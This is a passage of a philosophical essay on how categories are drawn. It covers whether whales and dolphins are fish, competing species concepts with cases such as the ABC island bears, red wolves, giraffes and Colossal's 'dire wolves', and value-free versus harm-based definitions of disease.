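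His conclusion changes the question about whales. Biologists do not classify whales as fish, but they don't classify tuna as fish either, because "fish" is not a scientific category. It therefore doesn't follow that they classify whales as *not* fish. Similarly, "beautiful painting" is not a scientific category, and nobody infers that science has shown *The Last Supper* not to be one.

Taylor then argues that the category also fails for everyday purposes. He says people stopped counting whales as fish because they wanted to agree with a scientific discovery. There was no such discovery, so the modern category does not serve the purpose for which people changed it. If people had instead wanted to reflect the discovery that fish are not a scientific category, they should have dropped the category, not just removed whales from it.

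Taylor argues that the older category of fish, which included whales, is too broad to help whalers. They might seem to have good reason to group whales with fish, since whales live in the sea, have roughly the shape of fish, and move and flee somewhat as fish do. But whalers don't hunt herring or salmon, so they need to know about whales rather than everything with fins.

### Cooking, fishing and trade

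Taylor concludes that we should reject the category "for folk and scientific purposes", though he says he has no space to examine other everyday uses. His conclusion requires those uses to fail too, and at least one seems to succeed.

A cook who knows how to handle cod has a good idea of how to handle haddock, trout or sea bass, because their flesh usually cooks and spoils quickly and contains fine bones. Whale meat is dark red and more like beef, so a cook has reason to exclude whales regardless of how biologists classify them. No clade would be more useful to the cook, because the smallest one that contains cod and shark also contains chickens. Some fish fit the category less well, such as fresh tuna, which people often cook like steak, but it is still the best category available.

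Fishing gives a more mixed result. Someone with a net or a rod can use much of the same equipment and knowledge for many species of fish, but neither would help much in hunting a whale. But a boat may also bring in squid and prawns, so "catch" is a better category than "fish" for deciding how much ice to carry. A fishmonger who sells all of these might likewise prefer "seafood". Customers still want to know which is which, and some are allergic to prawns but not to cod.

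So Taylor's argument supports a narrower conclusion. Wanting to agree with science is a bad reason to exclude whales, and whalers had little use for a category that included them. Neither point shows that people who cook and sell fish should give up the word. Taylor asks why people redrew the boundary, but a category redrawn for a bad reason may still be useful, just as the short list of planets might be useful even if it came from astrology.

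### Two courts on the meaning of "fish"

In 1818 a dispute over an inspection fee required a New York court to decide whether whales were fish. State law required inspectors to check fish oil and charge a fee. Samuel Judd, a merchant, had bought whale oil and refused to pay the inspector, James Maurice, who sued him. The naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill testified that whales are not fish. The jury in *Maurice v. Judd* found for Maurice, so whale oil counted as fish oil. The legislature later changed the law to exempt whale oil. Dupré learned about the case from D. Graham Burnett's history, *Trying Leviathan* (2007), after writing his essay.

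The law didn't define "fish oil", so the jury had to decide whose usage counted. On an interest-relative view, the jury would have done better to ask what the inspections were for. If they protected buyers from dirty or diluted oil, the jury needed to know whether buyers of whale oil faced the same risk. It could not have learned that from Mitchill's anatomy or the story of Jonah.

A California court faced the opposite situation in 2022, because the law did define "fish". The state's Endangered Species Act protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant" that qualifies, but doesn't mention insects in that list. Section 45 of the Fish and Game Code, however, defines a fish as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian", or a part, spawn or ovum of one. Insects are invertebrates. When the state's Fish and Game Commission made four bumblebee species candidates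 for protection, a group of farming organizations sued, and in *Almond Alliance v. Fish and Game Commission* the Court of Appeal decided for the Commission.

The judges accepted that people ordinarily think of fish as living in water. But they held that "fish" in the Act was a legal term of art without that limit, and noted that the state had already protected a land snail under the same definition. The farmers also had an argument from the wording, since it is strange for the Act to list amphibians separately if "fish" already covers them.

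California's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in September 2022. The chief justice wrote that people would misread the refusal as a ruling that bumblebees are fish, and that the legislature could amend the law. The appeal court's decision stood, and the bees became candidates for protection again.

We can learn little about the everyday category from the decision. Legislators wanted a short way to refer to many animals and could have used any word, as long as they defined it. They still needed the ordinary meaning, because the first item in their definition of "fish" is "a wild fish".

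### The argument over dolphins

Bloggers have debated similar questions, partly to argue about categories in general. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander opened a 2014 essay (later released as an episode by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) with atheists who say the Bible is wrong because it calls Jonah's whale a fish. Alexander replied that the ancient Hebrews would not have been wrong to call whales fish even if they had sequenced the genome of every animal in the sea. In one of his examples, which a commenter recalls in *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, King Solomon has one ministry for *dag*, the water animals, and another for *behemah*, the four-legged land animals. A single ministry for all mammals would have been less useful to him. Alexander went on to use the whale as an analogy in defending the classification of transgender people by the gender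 they identify with.

In June 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, argued on Twitter that dolphins are fish. He wrote that if we define fish by ancestry, humans, frogs and birds are fish too. He considered this absurd and concluded that we should define the word by features that matter to people, a definition that naturally covers all the "swimmy creatures".

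Zack M. Davis, a programmer, answered in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* and then at greater length in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021). The central claim of the longer piece is that ancestry matters because an animal's genome causes most of its other features. A blowhole is evidence that an animal is a dolphin, and therefore that it has flippers. Once we know that it is a dolphin, the blowhole is no further evidence about the flippers. A category that works like this lets people predict features they haven't checked. Davis could not find out how many bones a dolphin has, but was confident that nearly all members of a given species have the same number. Knowing only that an animal has fins and swims would not justify that confidence.

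Davis illustrates the argument with three points in a ten-dimensional space, where each dimension represents a feature. We can read *u* as a dolphin, *v* as a fish and *w* as a land mammal.

| Point | Features 1 to 3 | Features 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *u* (dolphin) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| *v* (fish) | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| *w* (land mammal) | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

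The dolphin matches the fish exactly on three features and the land mammal exactly on seven. If all ten count equally, the dolphin's distance is √28, or about 5.3, from the fish and √12, or about 3.5, from the land mammal. Davis thinks a rich language needs a word for each pairing, but that people will usually get more use out of the word that groups the dolphin with the land mammal, because it captures more features and they can't always tell in advance which features will matter. For someone who cares only about features 1 to 3, such as a net maker, the dolphin and the fish are the same.

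The example assumes that we can count features, which is harder than it looks. Taylor describes the pheneticists, an earlier school of biologists who tried to classify organisms by overall similarity without relying on any theory. On the usual account, they failed because they needed a theory to choose which features to compare. Davis's partial answer is that a shared genome produces similarities nobody has thought to list, such as the number of bones. This shows that there are many such similarities, but not that they outnumber the ones that come from living in water.

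Alexander's objection, in the comments on Davis's post, relies on convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals evolve similar features because they live in similar ways. Just after the ancestors of whales separated from those of their nearest land relatives, they were like land mammals in, say, 99 per cent of ways. Suppose whales are now like land mammals in 85 per cent of ways and like fish in 15 per cent. After another billion years in the sea, they might be like fish in 99 per cent. It would then be odd to insist on classifying them by ancestry, and they would not have become fish on any particular day. Alexander thinks crabs may already be in this position, since several lineages have separately evolved a crab's shape.

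Davis agrees that ancestry would lose its importance in that case, because the better category is the one that gives more useful information, and ancestry is usually just a good guide to that. Davis rejects only the conclusion that people may then categorize "however you want", since they can be wrong about which category is useful, and sometimes have a motive to get it wrong. Alexander had not claimed that categories are arbitrary, so the two agree on most of the theory. They still disagree about how often the similarities that come from living in water are the useful ones.

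Ancestry alone also can't justify the ordinary category, which includes sharks and excludes dolphins. In the diagram a dolphin would be on the human branch, so a tuna is more closely related to a dolphin than to a shark. Davis accepts this and defends paraphyletic groups. Tetrapods changed a great deal when they adapted to land, and it is reasonable to want a word for their relatives that didn't. But this defence relies on overall similarity, with ancestry as one of its causes, so it faces the same difficulty of counting features.

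Davis's point about history is stronger. In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle listed birds, fishes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as separate groups. This counts against Soares's suggestion that pedants excluded whales from the fish only after they had worked out the family tree. It also makes Dupré's explanation less complete, since a careful observer could see that whales were different without modern biology. Many people nevertheless went on calling whales fish for another two thousand years.

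Soares replied that his thread had been largely a joke and that he mostly agreed with Davis's criticisms. He still finds the ordinary category awkward, because someone watching a documentary about the sea has little use for a word that covers lungfish and lampreys but not sea turtles. Davis had objected to Soares's wish to abolish this narrower sense of "fish", but never to the accepted loose sense that covers all sea animals.

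## Species: many definitions and one legal word

Biologists lost little when they stopped treating fish as a formal group, because clades serve almost all the same purposes. They have found "species" much harder to give up, because wildlife laws and extinction statistics depend on the word. Yet biologists don't agree on what makes a group of organisms a species.

Species taxa are particular species, such as the brown bear, *Ursus arctos*. The species category is the class that contains all of them. Someone can be sure that brown bears form a real group and still doubt that species of bears, oaks and bacteria share anything that makes them all species.

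### Three species concepts and the ABC island bears

A species concept is an account of what makes a group a species. The best known is the ornithologist Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, which defines a species as populations whose members interbreed, or would if they met, and which are reproductively isolated from other populations. The phylogenetic concept groups organisms by ancestry. Some versions require a species to be a clade, and others define it as the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can tell apart from its relatives. The ecological concept defines a species as a lineage with its own niche, roughly the pressures its environment puts on it and the features it has for coping with them.

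All three have awkward cases. The biological concept doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce without mating, and nobody can test it on fossils. The phylogenetic concept can produce very many species, because a biologist with enough DNA can tell almost any isolated population from its neighbours. The ecological concept is hard to apply to generalists such as brown bears, which live on salmon in some places and on roots and moths in others.

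Taylor compares the concepts using the bears of Admiralty, Baranof and Chichagof (the "ABC" islands) in southeastern Alaska. Retreating ice stranded a population of polar bears there at the end of the last ice age, according to UC Santa Cruz's *DNA study clarifies relationship between polar bears and brown bears* (2013). Male brown bears then swam over from the mainland and mated with the females, and the population gradually turned into brown bears. This is a real case of the slow change that Scott Alexander imagined for whales.

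The study behind this account, *Genomic Evidence for Island Population Conversion Resolves Conflicting Theories of Polar Bear Evolution*, found that the bears are now mainly brown bear in appearance and DNA. The exceptions are their mitochondrial DNA and X chromosomes, as we would expect if the newcomers were male. Cubs inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, so incoming males could not replace it. Males pass their X chromosome only to their daughters, so the newcomers replaced the X chromosomes more slowly than the rest of the genome.

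Taylor argues that the ABC bears belong to the same species as both brown bears and polar bears on the biological concept, because they can exchange genes with both. On the ecological concept they belong only with brown bears, because they share the brown bear's adaptations and don't live by hunting on sea ice. Taylor thinks biologists need both groupings. They have to consider all the bears that interbred to explain how brown fur and polar bear mitochondria ended up in one population, but they have to leave out the ABC bears to explain how white fur helps a bear survive.

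Taylor's verdict on the biological concept is open to question. Brown bears and polar bears occasionally produce fertile hybrids in the wild, but most zoologists still count them as two species because this happens rarely. By Taylor's own description, members of a species exchange genes "in a relatively free manner", and somebody has to decide how free the exchange must be. If any successful mating is enough, all three groups are one species. If the exchange must be frequent, the ABC bears belong only with the brown bears that kept arriving from the mainland, and the biological and ecological concepts agree.

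Taylor doesn't work out how a phylogenetic definition would classify the bears, which depends on which DNA we use. By mitochondrial DNA, the ABC bears are closer to polar bears than to other brown bears. This would make brown bears paraphyletic, so a biologist who required species to be clades would have to split brown bears into several species or merge polar bears with them. Most nuclear DNA puts the ABC bears with the other brown bears and makes polar bears a separate branch. Why Evolution Is True's *A new study of polar bears underlines the dangers of reconstructing evolution* (2012) calls the paraphyly an illusion. That seems right, because mitochondrial DNA records only the female line. Both answers are attempts to reconstruct the same history, and one uses much better evidence, so the disagreement doesn't come from different interests.

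### Thirty-two concepts, and the bacteria

Taylor reports that Frank Zachos in 2016 and John Wilkins in 2018 each listed 32 species concepts, and that neither claimed to have found them all. The number is a little misleading because, as Taylor points out, most of the concepts combine or refine elements of the three above, and some apply only to particular kinds of organism.

Bacteria need their own species concept because they reproduce by dividing and also pick up genes from distant relatives. Microbiologists often sort them by average nucleotide identity, the percentage of DNA letters that match across the stretches two genomes share. They usually count two bacteria as the same species if the figure is about 95 per cent or more. They chose this threshold because it roughly matched the results of an older laboratory test.

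In 2018 Chirag Jain and colleagues compared about 90,000 genomes and found very few pairs that matched at between 83 and 95 per cent. If this gap is real, the threshold is like Margot's for planets, where moving the line a little would reclassify almost nothing. But in 2021 Connor Murray, Yingnan Gao and Martin Wu objected that the databases contain many near-copies of a few bacteria, often ones that cause disease, and that the gap may partly reflect what people have chosen to sequence. The threshold also doesn't work for animals. Humans and chimpanzees match at nearly 99 per cent of the positions that can be compared, so the threshold would make them one species.

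### One category, several or none

Philosophers have responded to this variety in three main ways. In 1984 Philip Kitcher defended pluralism, arguing that biologists have several legitimate interests that call for different groupings, all of them real. One of his examples is an all-female whiptail lizard that arose when two other species crossed. If it died out and the same cross produced it again, biologists could reasonably say that the species had returned. A biologist tracing lines of descent would instead call the new lizards a new species, because they would not descend from the old ones.

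Kitcher's pluralism gives biologists a reason to use several species concepts. Dupré's goes further because it also covers interests outside biology, such as those of cooks and foresters, and so allows groupings that no biologist would call a species.

Marc Ereshefsky agrees that biologists need several classifications but draws a more sceptical conclusion. In the 1990s he argued that if "species" covers interbreeding groups, ecological groups and branches of the family tree, it isn't the name of a single category. He suggested replacing it with terms such as "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies". He accepts that brown bears exist but doubts that all species are the same kind of thing. This is close to Brusse's view that "planet" had concealed more than one concept. Using a single word can also make totals misleading. If ornithologists count birds by one concept and botanists count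 orchids by another, the sum of the two figures isn't very informative.

Kevin de Queiroz, a biologist who studies reptiles, thinks the concepts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a river divides a population of lizards in two. Over many generations the two halves may come to differ in DNA, colour and diet, and may lose the ability to interbreed, in almost any order. De Queiroz argues that each species concept treats one of these changes as the point where one species becomes two. In his view there are two species as soon as the populations are evolving separately, and the later changes are evidence of that separate evolution.

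This explains why the concepts usually agree about lineages that split long ago and disagree about recent splits, where only some of the changes have happened. De Queiroz may have shown that biologists are mostly studying the same process, but they still have to decide how much separation is enough, because populations can be more or less separate. The ABC bears came from two lineages that had separated and then partly merged again. Lineages also exist at every scale, down to the lizards on a single island. In 2017 Jeet Sukumaran and Lacey Knowles used simulations to show that a popular statistical method for finding species in genetic data often picks out isolated populations within one species instead.

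### "Species" in the Endangered Species Act

Lawmakers can't easily adopt Ereshefsky's suggestion. Statutes and treaties protect species by name, and an inspector or a judge must be able to decide whether a particular animal is covered. Replacing "species" with several technical terms would mean rewriting those laws and then deciding which term applied to each animal already protected.

The US Endangered Species Act defines "species" very broadly, to include any subspecies and "any distinct population segment of any species of vertebrate fish or wildlife" that interbreeds when mature. The definition adds to the ordinary meaning without explaining it, so officials still have to rely on biologists to say what a species is. Under a 1996 policy, a population segment must be discrete from the rest of its species and significant to it. Even before then, the government could protect bald eagles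 in the states where they were dying out and leave the healthy population in Alaska unlisted. Populations of insects and plants can't be listed separately in this way, because the Act limits population segments to vertebrates.

The legal category of species is broader than the biological one because Congress wanted officials to be able to protect animals before they disappeared everywhere. It could cover the bald eagles of Ohio, which no biologist considers a species. California's definition of "fish" is also broadened for a practical purpose, but it departs much further from the ordinary meaning.

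A group's legal protection depends largely on whether it is listed. Killing or capturing an animal of an endangered species is generally illegal. Threatened species are those likely to become endangered. According to National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), species that the Fish and Wildlife Service lists as threatened after 20 August 2026 will receive only the protections that the agency writes for each of them. Before that, most of the protections for endangered species applied automatically to threatened species.

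The red wolf shows why the biology still matters. Red wolves once lived across much of the southeastern United States. By the 1970s the last of them were interbreeding with coyotes on the coast of Texas and Louisiana. The Service captured hundreds of animals, bred a captive population from 14 that it judged to be true red wolves, and in 1987 began releasing their descendants in North Carolina. Coyotes later reached that area too.

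In 2016 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues concluded from whole genomes that red wolves have about three-quarters coyote ancestry and one-quarter grey wolf ancestry, and that the mixing was recent. Other geneticists thought the same data were compatible with a much older lineage that later interbred with coyotes. Congress asked for an independent review, and in 2019 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the evidence supported treating the living red wolf as a species, *Canis rufus*. The committee relied on several kinds of evidence, including genomes and body size and shape. It added that DNA from older specimens could change this conclusion.

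If the committee had decided that red wolves were recent hybrids, the Service would have struggled to justify protecting them, since it has never adopted a general policy on hybrids. Yet the animals in North Carolina would have been the same, and so would any effect they have on the deer and raccoons they hunt. People who want a large predator in the Southeast may not care much how old its lineage is, but their case under the Act depends on its age.

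### Who should decide what goes on the list?

Legal protection and funding can depend on how species are classified, so some conservationists want more control over classification. In 2017 Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis complained in *Nature* of "taxonomy anarchy", in which anyone who follows the naming rules can publish a revision that splits one species into five or merges five into one. They proposed that the International Union of Biological Sciences, a federation of scientific bodies, should govern how taxonomists decide which groups count as species.

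Scott Thomson and more than 180 other researchers replied in 2018 that a species is a scientific hypothesis, which new evidence can overturn, and that a committee with the power to restrict such hypotheses would be interfering with science. They also thought Garnett and Christidis had confused classification with naming, which already had international rules. In 2020 Garnett, Christidis, Thomson and others jointly published principles for a single list of the world's species. The first is that the list should be based on science and free from outside interference.

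That seems a sensible compromise. Officials, unlike researchers, need one answer at a time. An official list can provide it without preventing anyone from publishing a different classification, as long as people remember that it is a working list.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose Red List rates each species' risk of extinction, long treated giraffes as one species with nine subspecies. That classification rested mainly on coat patterns, according to Muneza, Brown and colleagues in *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances of their taxonomy*. In an older Red List note, the IUCN called the single species an "interim consensus". In August 2025 a task force of specialists replaced the single species with four, in the IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*. The task force assessed how distinct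 each group was by checking whether different kinds of evidence, such as DNA, anatomy and geography, agreed.

The Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *4 giraffe species recognized in historic IUCN decision* quotes the geneticist Axel Janke, who says that giraffe species differ as much as brown bears and polar bears do. The ABC islands bears make this comparison less convincing. Better evidence comes from IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation*, which reports that giraffes from the four groups rarely interbreed in the wild, even when they live fairly close together. They do interbreed in zoos, so whether they count as separate species again depends on how we understand "potentially interbreeding". Other researchers have counted three species or eight, and IFAW, an animal welfare charity, acknowledges that the debate continues.

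The table shows the new species alongside older assessments of their subspecies. The population estimates are the Foundation's, as reported in TRT World's *Africa’s giraffes aren’t all the same*, and the Red List categories are from Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *Report on the Implementation of the Concerted Action for the Giraffe* (2025). The last column gives the plan in U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing the Giraffe* (2024), which adopted the four species nine months before the IUCN did.

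| Species | Estimated number | Earlier Red List categories of its subspecies | US proposal, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 7,000 | Critically Endangered (Kordofan, Nubian), Vulnerable (West African), Near Threatened (Rothschild's, now merged with Nubian) | Endangered |
| Reticulated | 21,000 | Endangered | Threatened |
| Masai | 44,000 | Endangered (Masai), Vulnerable (Luangwa) | Threatened |
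| Southern | 69,000 | Least Concern (Angolan), not assessed (South African) | Treated as threatened |

The Red List rated giraffes as a whole Vulnerable in 2016, according to Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species*. Southern giraffes make up almost half of the total and are increasing, which made the other giraffes look safer than they were. The IUCN planned to assess the four species separately in 2026, and the Giraffe Conservation Foundation expects that three of them may qualify as threatened. As the table shows, though, anyone who looked up the subspecies could already have learned that most were in trouble. The split adds little information about the risk but makes it harder to overlook, because governments and donors give more attention to a species than to a subspecies.

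The Service found that the southern giraffe didn't qualify as threatened but proposed to treat it as if it did, because it looks like the other giraffes. An inspector at a port can't easily tell which giraffe a piece of skin or bone came from. The Act expressly allows the Service to put an animal in a category to make enforcement easier, even if the animal doesn't meet the category's ordinary conditions.

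The split has also made some existing documents ambiguous, which was one of Garnett and Christidis's concerns. *Giraffa camelopardalis* used to mean every giraffe and now means only the northern one. An action plan under the Convention on Migratory Species has the old name in its title, so under the new classification someone could read it as covering about 7,000 animals instead of 140,000. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation has asked the parties to amend or replace the plan.

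Conservationists had an interest in this result. The genetic research began when the Foundation asked Janke's laboratory for markers to use in its fieldwork, and Michael Brown, who led the IUCN review, has co-edited the Foundation's report on giraffe numbers. Their interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it can't have produced the differences in the animals' skulls and genomes. It probably helps explain why researchers looked for those differences, and why the people involved were keen to have the groups recognised as species.

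### Colossal's "dire wolves"

In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read dire wolf DNA from a tooth and a skull, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and cloned the edited cells using domestic dogs as surrogate mothers. The dogs gave birth to three pale, heavily built pups.

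Beth Shapiro, the company's chief science officer, had earlier helped lead the research on the ABC bears. She told *New Scientist* that the company was using the morphological species concept, under which organisms belong to a species if they look like its members. The IUCN's specialists on wild dogs and their relatives replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor adequate substitutes for them. Many critics appealed to ancestry. Angela Perri and colleagues had concluded from ancient DNA in 2021 that the dire wolf's lineage separated from the grey wolf's more than five million years ago.

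Colossal estimated that the genomes of dire wolves and grey wolves are 99.5 per cent identical. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the two differ at about 12 million sites. The company had altered at most 20 of these in its pups. On the phylogenetic concept the pups are clearly grey wolves. The biological concept doesn't support calling them dire wolves either, since they could presumably breed with grey wolves and nobody can test whether they could breed with dire wolves. On the ecological concept they are not dire wolves yet, because they live in a fenced preserve where people feed them, whereas dire wolves hunted horses and bison.

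That leaves appearance, which is also difficult to judge. Nobody today has seen a living dire wolf, and what we know about their looks comes mostly from bones and inferences about a few genes. Shapiro later said that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits and that "dire wolf" was a colloquial name for them.

A pluralist doesn't have to accept Colossal's classification just because some species concept would allow it. Taylor's tests require us to ask what the classification is for. If the aim is to restore an animal that plays the dire wolf's part in nature, as the company has suggested, no one has shown that the pups serve it. But pluralists needn't agree with every critic. Kitcher's lizards returned without descending from the lizards that died out, so on his view the lack of continuous descent wouldn't stop a much more complete reconstruction from being a dire wolf. De Queiroz would have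 to say that the lineage had ended.

The choice of species concept could have practical effects. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, whose department includes the Fish and Wildlife Service, welcomed the pups and suggested that such technology could make the country less dependent on the endangered species list. If officials accepted resemblance as enough, they could let a species die out in the wild and count edited relatives as its replacement. The company also said it had cloned four red wolves from the cells of wild Gulf Coast animals with both coyote and red wolf ancestry. The Service would have to decide whether animals like these count towards the recovery of *Canis rufus*.

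## Disease: where facts about the body meet judgements of harm

When a doctor diagnoses a disease, an insurer may pay for treatment, an employer may allow time off and a court may excuse conduct that it would otherwise punish. So people have practical reasons to care what "disease" covers, as they do with "species". Biologists who disagree about the ABC bears agree that the classification doesn't depend on anyone's welfare, but philosophers of medicine disagree about whether welfare helps determine what counts as a disease. Some think that to call a condition a disease is to state a fact about the body, and others think it is partly to judge that the condition is bad for the person who has it.

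### Disease as poor function

The best-known account of disease that leaves values out is the philosopher Christopher Boorse's. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) uses "disease" as broadly as an old American Medical Association list did, which included broken bones, gunshot wounds and drowning. The word has to be this broad if health is the absence of disease, because otherwise someone with a fatal gunshot wound could count as perfectly healthy. Boorse's definition has four parts.

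- The reference class is the group with which we compare a person, and it consists of people of the same sex and age group.
- A normal function of a part of the body is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to its owner's survival and reproduction.
- A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions, when the occasion arises, at least as efficiently as is typical.
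- A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping typically helps people survive, so only the pumping is a function.

This account explains some distinctions that are hard to explain in terms of harm. Human bodies typically make insulin but not vitamin C. Someone who can't make insulin has diabetes even if daily injections keep them well, whereas nobody is ill merely because they have to get vitamin C from food. Lacking a cat's night vision could be more dangerous than being colour blind, but only colour blindness is a disease, because people typically have colour vision and don't have a cat's night vision. A disease can also benefit the person who has it. Cowpox protects against smallpox, and short sight might keep someone out of the infantry.

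Boorse admits that some cases don't fit his account. The old list of diseases included minor deformities of the ear that impair no function. Other diseases, such as hardening of the arteries, affect nearly everybody of a certain age, so people who have them are typical for their age. As a remedy, Boorse suggests also counting limitations caused by the environment as diseases, which would cover a whole population with lungs irritated by polluted air.

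The account also leaves room for two choices. Most functions vary continuously, and Boorse says that the distance below average at which disease begins can only be "conventionally chosen". He thinks this rarely matters, because most diseases reduce some function far below average. The other choice is which goal functions serve. An animal's behaviour usually helps the animal, its genes and its species at once, and Boorse grants that the choice among these depends on a biologist's interests. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to do the same. He thinks this choice doesn't make disease a matter of values, because whether a part of the body contributes to the chosen goal is still a factual question.

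### Compared with whom?

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objects that Boorse has no value-free way to choose the reference class. If we compared very heavy drinkers only with one another, their damaged livers would be typical of the class and so would count as healthy. Boorse can't reject this class on the grounds that the drinkers' livers are diseased, because his account uses the reference class to determine who is diseased.

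Boorse describes a proper reference class as a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, and Kingma examines whether each part of this description excludes groups of people with a disease. Such groups also occur in nature, and short-sighted people are more numerous than some age groups. People with the same genetic syndrome can be uniform enough for doctors to recognize it easily. If design means what genes produce, it includes Huntington's disease as well as sex. Appealing to natural selection doesn't reliably exclude disease either, since selection also preserves the sickle-cell gene, whose carriers have some protection against malaria.

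Kingma then imagines a rival theory that is exactly like Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality interferes with the reproductive function typical of all men, so it is a disease. On the rival theory, gay men are typical of their class, so they are healthy. We cannot choose between the theories using only facts about bodies.

Kingma expects Boorse to reply that the rival theory is about something other than health. Medicine could have studied that other thing, but choosing to study health doesn't make the concept of health evaluative, just as choosing to build a house from wood doesn't make "wood" an evaluative concept. Kingma accepts this but thinks the reply concedes too much. Someone who asks whether homosexuality is a disease wants to know which way of drawing the line is right, and Boorse's theory implies an answer only once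 somebody has chosen the reference classes.

Other philosophers have looked for a factual way to choose reference classes. Wiśniewski proposes ruling out any class whose defining feature itself reduces its members' chances of survival, which excludes people with diabetes. But Kingma argues in *A note on being healthy* that a rule loose enough to admit people over 70 would also admit people with glucose in their urine, because the glucose is only a sign of the diabetes that harms them. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) argues instead that the charge of circularity demands too much of a theory. That may be fair, since few theories can justify all their starting points, but it doesn't settle which classes to use when people disagree.

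Boorse replied in 2014 that he was describing the concept doctors already have, and that rival concepts "exist only in the minds of philosophers". The dispute is therefore partly about what doctors do, and Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, examines a case in which they depart from the concept Boorse describes. In 1994 the World Health Organization defined osteoporosis as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. If bone density follows a bell curve, only about six in a thousand young women fall that low. But bones thin with age, and by this definition about 22 million women and 5.5 million men in the European Union had osteoporosis in 2010. Doctors often compare older men with young women too, ignoring both the patient's age and sex.

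Doctors compare older patients' bone density with that of young adults because they want to predict fractures. Comparing 80-year-olds with other 80-year-olds would label most of them normal, although many are likely to break a bone. Boorse recognizes the problem and suggests that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right comparison for everyone. He also recognizes that this would make the menopause a disease.

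Osteoporosis is good evidence against the claim that doctors always compare like with like. It doesn't show that they choose reference classes to suit themselves for every disease, and doctors can diagnose pneumonia without debating the reference class. But osteoporosis is not the only difficult case. *Current Dilemmas in Defining the Boundaries of Disease* (2017) argues that Boorse's theory gives too little guidance about polycystic ovary syndrome, chronic kidney disease and heart attacks.

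### Harm as a second condition

Wakefield (2014) agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires a dysfunction and that dysfunction is a factual matter, but adds that the dysfunction must harm the person by the standards of their culture. Wakefield, who writes mainly about mental disorder, defines a mechanism's functions as the effects that explain why natural selection produced or kept it. A dysfunction occurs when the mechanism can't perform one of these functions.

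Requiring both harm and a failed mechanism explains some mistakes well. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in the American South, described "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. Slaveholders thought running away was bad, but no mechanism in the people who ran had failed, so on Wakefield's account Cartwright was wrong about the facts as well as the morals. Similarly, a child who can't read because nobody has taught them is badly off but has no disorder.

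Critics question the factual part. Some conditions that nearly all psychiatrists call disorders may be reactions that evolved to deal with danger or loss. Evolution also produces a lot of variation, so there may be no sharp point at which a mechanism stops working properly. And it is much harder to establish what a mechanism for sadness evolved to do than what a heart does.

Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, argues against the harm condition instead. He points out that medicine recognizes many diseases that never bother anyone. Pathologists define emphysema by a kind of damage to the air spaces of the lung, and by that definition up to half of all people have it, mostly without symptoms. In a survey of Americans, 18 per thousand said a health worker had ever told them they had emphysema. Wakefield replies that a person can have a diseased part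 without having a disease. Boorse answers that anyone with an inflamed prostate has prostatitis, and that doctors don't draw Wakefield's distinction.

Boorse seems to be right about how pathologists speak. But the survey figure suggests that people outside the laboratory usually mean something narrower, and Boorse himself says that pathologists and clinicians often use the same names differently. So Wakefield's account may better describe what patients and insurers mean by "disorder", and Boorse's may better describe what pathologists mean by "disease".

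The harm condition also has a problem. Fagerberg (2023), reviewing a book of exchanges between Wakefield and his critics, reports that the philosopher Rachel Cooper objects to the idea that harm is whatever society disvalues. If a harmless dysfunction becomes a source of shame because neighbours are prejudiced, then on a simple reading of Wakefield it becomes a disorder, though it might seem more sensible to say that the neighbours are doing the harm.

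### Disease as what medicine has reason to treat

Another view defines disease by the role of doctors. In its simplest version, diseases are whatever doctors treat. Boorse points out that doctors also perform circumcisions and cosmetic surgery and prescribe contraceptives, though no textbook lists a foreskin or an unwanted pregnancy as a disease. And many recognized diseases have no treatment.

Defining a disease as a condition we have *reason* to treat solves the second problem, because we can have reason to treat a condition before we know how. It doesn't solve the first, because we also have good reasons to prescribe contraceptives, which would make fertility a disease. Cooper's own account, from 2002, adds the conditions that a disease is bad to have, that the person who has it is unlucky, and that medicine could in principle treat it. Fertility isn't a disease on this account because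 being fertile isn't bad luck.

But bad luck requires a comparison, just as poor function does. A woman of 85 with thin bones is unlucky compared with a woman of 30, but perhaps not compared with other women her age. The view also makes it harder to say that doctors treat something *because* it is a disease, since having reason to treat it is part of what makes it a disease. The view's main advantage is that it makes the argument about what doctors ought to do, which is often what people disagree about in practice.

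### Homosexuality, 1973

In December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from the association's manual of mental disorders. Opponents forced a ballot of the members, who upheld the decision in April 1974 by 5,854 votes to 3,810. As with Pluto, many people thought it absurd to settle such a question by voting.

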